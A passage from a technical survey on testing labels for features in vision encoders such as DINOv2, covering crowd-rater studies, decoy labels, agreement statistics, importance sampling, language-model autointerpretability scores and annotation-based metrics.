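None of these tests includes a prediction whose true reason is known in advance. One could create such predictions with class-specific coloured marks like those Athanasiadis and colleagues used to test stitching. A linear head trained on DINOv2's vectors for the marked photographs would probably rely on the marks, and one could confirm this by swapping the marks on new photographs. The bank should contain phrases for the mark, the object and the background. Each method would be scored on how often it returns the phrase for the mark, such as "blue square" for a marked photograph of a cat on a cushion.

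Another test, which needs no new training, is to swap phrases between the models. If a phrase explains DINO's prediction in particular, it should do better in the insertion and deletion test on DINO than a phrase TEXTER chose for ResNet-50's prediction on the same photograph. For a Bedlington terrier, TEXTER's phrases for ResNet-50 describe the silver-gray coat, and those for DINO ViT-S/8 describe the sheep-like face and narrow muzzle. Yamauchi and colleagues take such differences as evidence of how the encoders differ. Swapping the phrases would show whether the classifiers' responses differ in the same way, at least where the phrases refer to different parts of the dog.

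## Human raters: captions for class vectors and labels for top-activating images

People can judge whether a word fits a picture without using CLIP, so their answers avoid the circularity of scores like CLIP-Score. But the meaning of a high approval rate depends on which pictures the raters see, which answers count as approval, and how often the raters would approve a wrong word.

### One word for each class vector

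Moayeri and colleagues decoded words from the 1,000 class vectors of each of three ImageNet classifiers, then asked crowd workers to check the words. The classifiers were a Swin transformer, a ResNet-50, and a DINO ViT-S/8 with a classifier head. Before decoding, the researchers multiplied each model's class vectors by a constant so that their entries varied as much as those of the image vectors used to fit the aligner. This greatly improved the words, especially for the transformers, which suggests that the aligner does badly on inputs unlike its training data.

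The aligner then mapped each class vector into CLIP's space. ZeroCap, a captioning method that uses a CLIP vector to guide GPT-2, completed the phrase "Image of a" for each mapped vector. Moayeri and colleagues restricted each completion to one word to limit made-up content from GPT-2.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a collage of images from the class and said whether the word described the main object. They could choose "yes", "somewhat" (it describes a similar object), "no, but it describes another object common in the images", or "no, it is unrelated". Two workers answered for each class and model, earning five cents per task.

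| Model | Any answer except "unrelated" | Main or similar object | Main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 94.48% | 84.60% | 69.51% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.14% | 88.37% | 71.36% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 92.18% | 76.45% | 60.47% |

The paper's main result, that the method works in over 92% of cases, comes from the first column. DINO's word for the water tower class, "freeway", counts as a success there if workers noticed roads in the collage. Moayeri and colleagues point out that such words could help find misleading cues that a classifier has learned. But if the first column were used to test labels, "ski" would also pass for a snow feature, because skis are common in pictures of snow.

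The task was also much easier than labelling an unknown feature. The researchers knew the right answer in advance, as with the output neurons in CLIP-Dissect's test, and they knew which images to show. For an unknown unit in DINOv2, they would have only the images that activate it, which might have several things in common or nothing obvious.

The workers' agreement raises another doubt. For DINO, two workers agreed on whether a word was unrelated in 85.77% of cases. Moayeri and colleagues call agreement generally high and give 25% as the random rate. But two workers who each answered "related" 92.18% of the time, whatever the word, would agree in 0.9218² + 0.0782² = 85.6% of cases. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

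κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The published rates give about 0.01 for DINO, 0.02 for Swin and 0.06 for ResNet-50, so one worker's answers did little to predict which words the other rejected. The same rates imply that both workers rejected only about seven of DINO's 1,000 words. Yet a printed sample of 44 classes includes at least seven words with no obvious connection to their class, such as "coral" for a spindle, "Saturn" for a packet, "neuron" for a ballpoint pen and "comet" for a T-shirt, so the workers apparently accepted many bad words.

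### How often do people accept a wrong label?

A decoy is a label that researchers know is wrong and mix in with the real ones. A yes-rate is hard to interpret without decoys, and Moayeri and colleagues don't report using any decoys.

Suppose workers accept 92% of correct labels, 60% of labels that are wrong but fit the same scenes, such as "boat" for a water unit, and 5% of absurd labels, such as "bicycle" for the same unit. If half of a method's labels are correct and the other half are wrong but fit the same scenes, an accepted label is correct with probability 0.92/(0.92 + 0.60), or 61%. This is only a little higher than the 50% probability before rating. If all the errors were absurd, the probability would be 95%.

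The acceptance rates also show what share of the labels is correct. If Y is the overall yes-rate, t the rate for correct labels and d the rate for wrong ones, then

share correct = (Y − d) / (t − d)

A yes-rate of 84% would mean that 91% of the labels are correct if the errors are absurd, but only 75% if they are related. The decoys should therefore resemble the errors that the labelling method is likely to make. For a borrowed label, these are words for things that often appear alongside the correct one, and words that are slightly too broad or too narrow. Estimating t also requires labels known to be correct, which could come from the class names of a classifier's output neurons.

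In Text-to-Concept, words from neighbouring classes would have made good decoys. All three models produced "python" for the boa constrictor, and two of them produced it for the eastern diamondback rattlesnake. Neither snake is a python, but a worker looking at a collage of coiled snakes might well choose "yes".

### Why top-activating images flatter a label

For features without a known class, raters usually see the images that activate the feature most. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label. The score is the share of those images that contain the concept. In a similar crowd study for CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng paid three workers five cents per task to rate how well a label described a neuron's ten top images on a five-point scale. Oikarinen and Weng separately evaluated 500 randomly chosen neurons and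 judged 65.5% of CLIP-Dissect's labels to be a good match. They acknowledge that human evaluations are usually limited to a few top images.

Those images can be misleading. Suppose 400 of 10,000 photographs contain water, and our unit in DINOv2 fires on 300 of the 10,000. The 100 strongest activations are all on photographs of water. Of the other 200, only 40 contain water, and the rest show blue tarpaulins, glass buildings and clear skies. Raters who see the top 20 images will approve the label "water". But only 140 of the 300 photographs that activate the unit (47%) contain water, and the unit misses 260 of the 400 photographs that contain water. The correlation between whether the unit fires and whether a photograph contains water is 0.38.

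The top images also cannot rule out a label that is too broad. For example, "outdoors" fits 20 pictures of lakes as well as "water" does.

Weak activations can also have their own meaning. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that labelling from extreme activations is a good approximation for many purposes but misses valuable information in weaker ones.

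### Sampling the whole range

Raters can cover the whole range of activations if they judge images individually instead of as a set. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed workers a label and 15 images and asked them to select the images that contain the concept. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations. The workers only had to recognise the concept, such as a ground beetle, and did not need to know anything about the neuron.

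At $0.004 per judgement, three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600 for a single label. A small random sample is much cheaper but nearly useless for rare concepts. Each ImageNet class has 50 images in the set, so a random sample of 180 would contain an average of 0.18 images from a given class.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. SigLIP first estimates how likely the concept is in every image. The team's revised version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), draws image x with probability

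q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 / N

where N is the number of images and q_SigLIP is proportional to |ā(x) · c̄(x)|, the product of the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate, both standardised. Each answer then gets the weight 1/(N · q(x)), so an image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample counts one fiftieth as much. SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate noisier but do not systematically favour the labels SigLIP would choose. The method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling.

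The saving from SigLIP-guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* simulated both this method and uniform sampling with 180 images per neuron. When SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, the estimated correlation was off by 9% on average, compared with 68% for uniform sampling. For the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised worst, the error was 27% with either method. Some of the most interesting features of a caption-free encoder may be among the concepts SigLIP recognises poorly, because a text-aligned model has learned little about them.

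### Noisy answers

The workers had good records (over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%), but they made many mistakes. A batch of 15 images takes about 15 seconds. Oikarinen and colleagues first estimated an error rate of 13%, using five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". *Beyond Top Activations* raised the estimate to 23%, using ten neurons and more images.

At this error rate, false positives would far outnumber the true examples of a rare concept. If a worker with a 23% error rate looked through all 50,000 images for a class with 50 members, they would find 38 or 39 of the members and wrongly select almost 11,500 other images. Workers probably make fewer errors on images that look nothing like the concept, but even a 1% error rate would give about 500 false positives.

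Majority voting among three workers only reduces a 23% error rate to about 13%. The team instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the answers. If they assume in advance that the concept is in 5% of the images, two yeses and one no give

0.05 · 0.77² · 0.23 / (0.05 · 0.77² · 0.23 + 0.95 · 0.23² · 0.77) ≈ 0.15

A majority vote would have recorded this image as certainly containing the concept. Even three yeses only raise the probability to 66%.

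The team also tried replacing the fixed 5% prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image. This reduced the error further, but SigLIP is a text-aligned model, and its estimate can outweigh the workers' answers. If SigLIP gives a probability of 0.9 and two of three workers say the concept is absent, the calculation still gives a 0.73 probability that it is present. The fixed 5% is therefore the better choice for an independent check on a transferred label.

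### Results with the whole range

The final study covered 100 random neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Five labelling methods produced 1,000 pairs of neuron and label, and three workers rated 180 images for each pair. The ratings cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 for uniform sampling and majority voting. The smaller 2025 version used two workers and 90 images per pair, and cost $720.

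Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, uses SigLIP to find the concept that best predicts a neuron's full range of activations. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, and INVERT uses the dataset's class labels. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe a neuron's top-activating images. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test hypotheses. The table gives the average correlations reported in *Beyond Top Activations*.

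| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 5% | ResNet-50, SigLIP's estimate | ViT, fixed 5% | ViT, SigLIP's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

All these values are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for 4% of the variance in the neuron's activation. CLIP-Dissect's labels average at most 0.157 here, although 65.5% of its labels were a good match in the earlier evaluation. The two evaluations used different neurons and measures, and rating errors lower correlations, so the labels are probably somewhat better than these numbers suggest. Some neurons also have no good one-word label, such as one in the ResNet-50 that is active on both trains and invertebrates.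 A few neurons in the ViT, however, have correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats.

The two methods that write free descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The team suggests that these methods concentrate on the top images, which makes their labels too specific for weaker activations, and that the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it directly. No workers rated the same labels on top images alone, which would show how much the ranking depends on which images they see.

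Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant only with SigLIP's estimates (p = 0.06 and 0.43 with the fixed 5%). SigLIP also chose Linear Explanations' labels, so its larger lead with those estimates could be partly circular. Less noise is another possible reason, since it should raise all the correlations. MAIA's correlation in the ViT also more than doubled, even though SigLIP didn't help choose its labels.

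The team also ran a test that did not depend on the raters. For each of the ten classes in another dataset, CIFAR-10, they found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation picked out images of that class. The average AUROC was 0.787 for Linear Explanations, 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. These results support the overall ranking, although the differences among the first three are small.

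Agreement between workers was poor in the main study, with a kappa of 0.274 for the ResNet-50 and 0.191 for the ViT. On the ten validation neurons, the crowd workers reached 0.395, while three of the researchers reached 0.774 when they rated the images. Part of the disagreement therefore came from careless or hurried work and part from the labels. For example, MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as a label, and nobody can reliably mark which images contain that.

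### A protocol for the "water" unit

The large study's design would work for our unit in DINOv2 with a few changes, although neither of its classifiers was self-supervised and its two neuron samples did not come from a sparse autoencoder.

Researchers should select the images using DINOv2's own activations, on photographs that were not used to find the label. If they searched for "water" with CLIP and showed workers the results, the workers would confirm that CLIP can find water, whichever unit had received the label. *Beyond Top Activations* tested sampling by the square of the standardised activation, again mixed with some uniform sampling. This method needs no text-aligned model. It was less efficient than using SigLIP but still much better than uniform sampling. A simpler option is to divide the activations into bands. For language-model features, the research group EleutherAI samples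 examples from the deciles of a feature's activations and adds 20 random examples on which the feature is inactive.

Images selected by activation will include few pictures of water that don't activate the unit. The researchers should add some, such as pictures of puddles and full glasses, from an annotated collection and report them separately because they are not a random sample.

Each image then gets five labels: "water", the related decoys "boat" and "sky", the broader "outdoors", and the label of an unrelated unit. Different workers should judge each label, so that no worker can guess which one the researchers hope to confirm. With 180 images and three workers per label, this takes 2,700 judgements and costs $10.80 at the rate above. If "boat" predicts the unit's activation as well as "water" does, then "water" has failed as a label, regardless of how many workers approved it.

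With 180 images, three workers and the fixed 5%, the team expected a correlation to be off by about 25% of its value, so distinguishing 0.45 for "water" from 0.40 for "boat" would require more images. Rating both labels on the same images helps because some of the error is shared, but images that contain only one of the two matter most.

The result for each label should include kappa. When kappa is low, a few careful raters can repeat part of the task to find out whether the workers or the label caused the disagreement. Specialised labels need raters who know the subject. Most crowd workers can recognise water, but many would have trouble telling an estuary from a lake, so relying on them puts precise labels at a disadvantage against simple ones.

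### What raters cannot see

Even careful raters judge only what is in the picture, so they can't separate snow from skis if every image shows both. They also can't tell whether a readout uses the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* limits its claims to what activates a neuron and leaves the neuron's effect on the output to other methods. The workers' answers about the "water" unit would be the same if a segmentation head gave that unit's direction no weight. People could help test for such an effect by judging the results of an intervention, for example by comparing segmentation maps before and after steering and saying what had changed, without knowing the unit's label.

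## An automatic rater for vision features, checked against people

The crowd study sketched for the "water" unit costs $10.80, so repeating it for all 12,288 units in a dictionary would cost over $130,000. Researchers who study language models often avoid this expense by using a second language model as the rater. In the method Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes a tentative description of what a neuron responds to, based on examples, then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the score to vision encoders, including DINOv2, and compares it with people's answers in a small survey.

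### Captions in place of pictures

Chiaburu and colleagues turned the pictures into text so that a language model could rate them. They cut each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and had LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 tiles. They had trained their sparse autoencoders on patch vectors, so they could average a unit's activation over each tile. They converted these averages to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

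For each unit, the researchers took the ten pictures with the highest average activation. Gemma, an open language model, received the captions and activations for five of them and wrote a one-sentence label. It then received the label and the captions, but not the activations, for the other five top pictures and five random ones, and predicted the activation of all 160 tiles in these ten pictures. Because the test pictures are new, a label that fits only an accidental feature of the first five should score badly.

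The team scored the 200 units in each dictionary with the highest average activation, considering only units that fire on more than 320 tiles. The results therefore describe the most active units and may not hold for units that fire less often.

### The score for one unit

One of the paper's examples is a DINOv2 unit that Gemma labelled as responding to green vegetation. The paper prints the activations for eleven of the 160 tiles:

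| | First six tiles | Last five tiles |
|---|---|---|
| True activation | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 |
| Predicted activation | 9, 8, 4, 9, 9, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The true activations average 3.36 and the predictions average 4. If we multiply each tile's two deviations from these averages and add up the products, we get 68. The squared deviations add up to 30.5 for the true activations and 172 for the predictions, so the correlation is

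68 / √(30.5 × 172) = 0.94

Over all 160 tiles it was 0.76. A prediction of 9 for a true 5 costs little, because correlation ignores scale.

Each picture has 16 tiles, so the first six tiles should come from one picture and the last five from another. If Gemma had predicted 5 for every tile in the first picture and 0 for every tile in the second, the correlation would have been 0.97, higher than for its actual predictions. A label can therefore score well by separating the top pictures from the random ones, even if it doesn't indicate where in the picture the unit is active, so "forest scene" might score as well as "leaves".

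### DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP

The photographs came from CUB (5,794 bird pictures), 100 ImageNet classes (about 200 pictures each), and Caltech101 (4,572 object pictures). Of the three encoders, only SigLIP was trained on captions. The team trained three kinds of autoencoder on each encoder. The table gives the mean score, with averages over the nine rows added at the bottom.

| Autoencoder | Photographs | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT | SigLIP |
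|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | CUB | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Plain | ImageNet | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Plain | Caltech101 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| TopK | CUB | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| TopK | ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TopK | Caltech101 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | CUB | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Matching pursuit | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Matching pursuit | Caltech101 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
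| Average | | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Training with captions gives SigLIP no consistent advantage. It scores higher than DINOv2 with the plain autoencoder, though barely so on CUB, and lower with matching pursuit. Matching pursuit builds each code by choosing one unit at a time, and its rows are the most relevant to the dictionaries discussed so far because at most 100 of the 12,288 units are active on a patch. The TopK dictionary keeps 20% of its units active, about 2,460 for a DINOv2 vector of 384 numbers, and the plain one has about half its units active. Neither is sparse in the usual sense, so their low scores are weak evidence about sparser dictionaries.

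The comparison of encoders isn't quite even. All dictionaries had the same number of units, which is 32 times the length of DINOv2's vectors but only 16 times the length of the others. The average for SigLIP's matching-pursuit dictionaries also leaves out 81 of the 600 units, because their true and predicted activations were all zero and no correlation could be computed. The corresponding DINOv2 averages include every unit.

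As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the tiles for 100 DINOv2 units. The mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry information about the activations. But shuffling the captions would push any label's score toward zero, whether or not the label is right. The paper doesn't report a control that tests whether the label matters, such as keeping the captions in place and giving Gemma the label of a different unit, like the decoys for human raters.

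Gemma's size made little difference above four billion parameters. The mean was 0.20 with the two-billion version of Gemma 4 and between 0.33 and 0.35 with the three larger ones. The autoencoder helped somewhat. On CUB, the plain autoencoder's units scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the neurons in DINOv2's final layer.

### Sixteen people and two units

The survey used two units from DINOv2's matching-pursuit dictionary for CUB, one for branches and one for water. For each unit, participants saw five photographs marked with the unit's activation (0, 1 or 2) and described what the unit responded to. They then predicted its activations for ten more photographs. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable descriptions, and most of these named branches and water, as Gemma did. The task took 25 minutes on average.

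| Unit | Gemma's score | Participants' mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Chiaburu and colleagues also computed a score for each photograph and compared Gemma's scores with the participants'. Six of the 20 photographs had no true activation anywhere, so a correlation could not be computed for them. For the other 14, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma correctly predicted that the unit would be inactive for four of the six photographs without activation.

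The team takes this as evidence that the score reflects label quality as people perceive it. The survey supports only the narrower claim that Gemma and people find the same photographs easy. Even this agreement may come partly from the difference between the units, since Gemma and people both did better on the water unit. An automatic rater is mainly used to separate good labels from bad ones, and the survey included no bad labels. *C²R* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders for language models, describes a somewhat better check. Three people repeated the automatic rater's task on 30 units, and their scores correlated with the rater's at 0.74. A vision survey of that size should include units that Gemma labelled badly.

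The water unit closely resembles the running example, and its score of 0.88 is very high. But CUB contains only photographs of birds, in which a smooth blue surface low in the picture is usually water. The score doesn't measure how the unit responds to blue tarpaulins or desert horizons.

### When a low score is the captioner's fault

Gemma never receives a picture or a DINOv2 vector. Its only evidence of what a tile shows is LLaVA's captions, and LLaVA 1.5 relies on a CLIP image encoder. The result is therefore a borrowed label, even though nobody fitted an aligner. DINOv2 contributes only the numbers Gemma uses to identify which captions matter.

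Gemma can't name anything that LLaVA leaves out, or use it to make predictions. Each tile is only 56 pixels wide, and LLaVA describes it without seeing the rest of the picture. Thasarathan and colleagues' DINOv2 units for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes would probably score badly, because a caption about a grey surface with a diagonal edge doesn't convey the perspective. Such a unit could respond perfectly consistently and still score near zero. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score comes from the unit and how much from the captioner or the language model. They also found that the most common words in Gemma's labels were rather generic.

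One could separate these causes by training a regression to predict a unit's activation from the caption text alone. If the regression also failed on new tiles, the captions would lack the necessary information, and the low score would not be evidence against the label. If it succeeded, the problem would be the label or Gemma's predictions.

The captioner can also make a score too high. In the vegetation example, LLaVA describes one tile as water, "possibly a lake or a river". If it wrote something similar for every smooth blue tile, a unit that responds to smooth blue surfaces would score well with the label "water".

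Chiaburu and colleagues point out that newer vision-language models could work directly from the pictures. This would avoid losing information in captioning, but the words would then depend on what the vision-language model's own image encoder detects.

### Other interpretability metrics

Scoring a label takes many calls to a language model, so a metric that needs less computation would be useful if it gave the same answer. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with six others across the 27 combinations of encoder, autoencoder and dataset. The six were reconstruction accuracy, the share of active units, the largest similarity between any two dictionary directions (coherence), the distance from each direction to the nearest real patch vector, the share of unit pairs that are ever active together (connectivity), and the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a unit's activating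 pictures are according to a different encoder.

Only three of the 21 pairs among the seven metrics had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and none of those three involved the autointerpretability score or the monosemanticity score. Two of the three correlations went in the opposite direction to what Chiaburu and colleagues expected. For example, dictionaries with fewer active units had more similar directions. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that encoders represent concepts as nearly perpendicular directions, predicts the reverse. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric can establish whether a feature is interpretable.

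A dictionary with good reconstruction or high sparsity still needs its labels tested. The broader conclusion is less certain, because some of the metrics could hardly have correlated with anything. Connectivity had its maximum value of 1 in 23 of the 27 combinations. Coherence depends on the single most similar pair among 75 million. The monosemanticity score, as the paper computes it, divides by the number of all picture pairs, so a unit fully active on 1% of the pictures scores at most about 0.0001, even if those pictures are identical. The encoder used to measure similarity also changes with the encoder under study. Correlating the autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores unit by unit, within one dictionary, would be a fairer test than correlating averages.

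### Scoring units against human annotations

Existing annotations can replace both the captioner and the rater. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared units in CLIP and DINOv2 with CUB's 312 attributes of birds and COCO's 80 kinds of object. They searched for the unit whose firing best matches each concept, as measured by the F1 score:

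F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pictures where the unit fires and the concept is present, FP the number where only the unit fires, and FN the number where only the concept is present. They also tried sets of up to three units, counting a set as active when any of its units fires.

On CUB, single DINOv2 units matched the attributes poorly at every dictionary size. Sets of units matched them considerably better, and the difference was larger than in CLIP. An attribute such as a striped breast is therefore often spread over several DINOv2 units, and a label that assigns the whole attribute to one unit will be too broad.

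A unit may match a concept well because it responds to something that often appears with the concept. For one unit that matched "sports ball", all four top pictures were about tennis, and one showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues tested for such errors by editing photographs with an image generator. They made 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes and 2,534 in which one kind of object disappears. Their second score, TAPAScore, measures how often the matched units switch on when a concept appears and off when it disappears, minus how often they switch in the wrong direction. If the "sports ball" unit stayed active after the ball was removed from a tennis picture, that pair would add nothing to the score.

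The two scores can disagree. For one type of CLIP dictionary, larger versions matched CUB's annotations better but responded much less reliably to the edits. Reliability declined less in DINOv2. When the team replaced trained CLIP autoencoders with an untrained one, TAPAScore fell to nearly zero, while the monosemanticity score hardly changed. This is another reason not to worry that Chiaburu and colleagues' score doesn't correlate with monosemanticity.

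The edits are imperfect. Units matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone switched in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for objects. One in five is a substantial error rate for a test of selectivity, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The method also covers only annotated concepts. Neither list includes water, so our unit would need new annotations. An editor could then remove the water from under a boat and leave the boat in place.

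### Drawing the label

If nobody has annotated a concept, an image generator can make pictures of it, as in Ferrando and colleagues' test of descriptions for SigLIP units. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *CoSy* as a general test of labels for vision neurons. They generated 50 pictures from a label with Stable Diffusion XL and compared the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One score is again AUROC. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

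Correct class names had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49, so the test can detect a completely wrong label. Kopf and colleagues also applied it to 50 inner neurons of DINO ViT-S/8. Labels that CLIP-Dissect had borrowed from CLIP averaged 0.95, compared with 0.73 for INVERT and 0.59 for MILAN, which writes free descriptions. In a supervised ViT, INVERT scored higher than CLIP-Dissect (0.89 versus 0.78).

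The 0.95 is encouraging for borrowed labels, but the generator can cause errors just as the captioner can. MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to draw, so the generator may account for part of its low score. The generator can also make a wrong label look right. Generated pictures of skis usually include snow, so the snow unit that received the label "ski" would pass easily unless the prompt asked for skis away from snow, such as on a garage wall.

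*LINE* (2026) still reports results on CoSy, although it also generates pictures while searching for its labels. If the search and the test use similar generators, the same quirks in the generated pictures can help a label in both.

### Removing and adding annotations

Any of these methods could give a high score to a label that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al.) proposes two sanity checks for this, both of which start from the correct annotations for a neuron's concept. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of them to imitate a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random false ones until the total doubles, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

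They tested 18 scores on vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of the neurons in every test. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The table shows how often some of the scores fell on real networks.

| Score | Example of its use | Half the annotations removed | False annotations added |
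|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | Linear Explanations | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | Autointerpretability score | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | Klotz and colleagues | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC, neuron as detector | CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in mean activation | CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Share of top inputs with the concept | Human rating of top images | 98.7% | 0.0% |

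CoSy's scores fail because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 20 pictures of herons among 10,000, and its label is "flying heron", which fits ten of them. Compared with the label "heron", AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the other ten herons are a tiny share of the 9,990 negatives, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Generated pictures make this error hard to avoid, because the photographs used for comparison may contain the concept too, and nobody has marked which ones do.

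The autointerpretability score has the opposite weakness and can miss labels that are too broad. If a label for the heron neuron wrongly covers 20 further pictures, a random sample of 25 will contain 0.05 of them on average, so it will almost never reveal the mistake. Scoring individual tiles gives Chiaburu and colleagues some protection, because the top pictures also contain tiles without the concept. This helps only if the unit's activation differs between tiles with and without the concept, and in the vegetation example it barely did.

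Oikarinen and colleagues emphasise that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. Neither test simulates a label for something that usually accompanies the right concept. In the earlier example, "ski" would still have a correlation of 0.89 with the snow unit.

The choice of pictures also matters when the correct labels are known. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. The correlation score got 0.88 with uniform sampling but only 0.66 with top and random inputs. Chiaburu and colleagues could keep their captions and language model and change only how they choose pictures, using importance sampling as in the crowd study.
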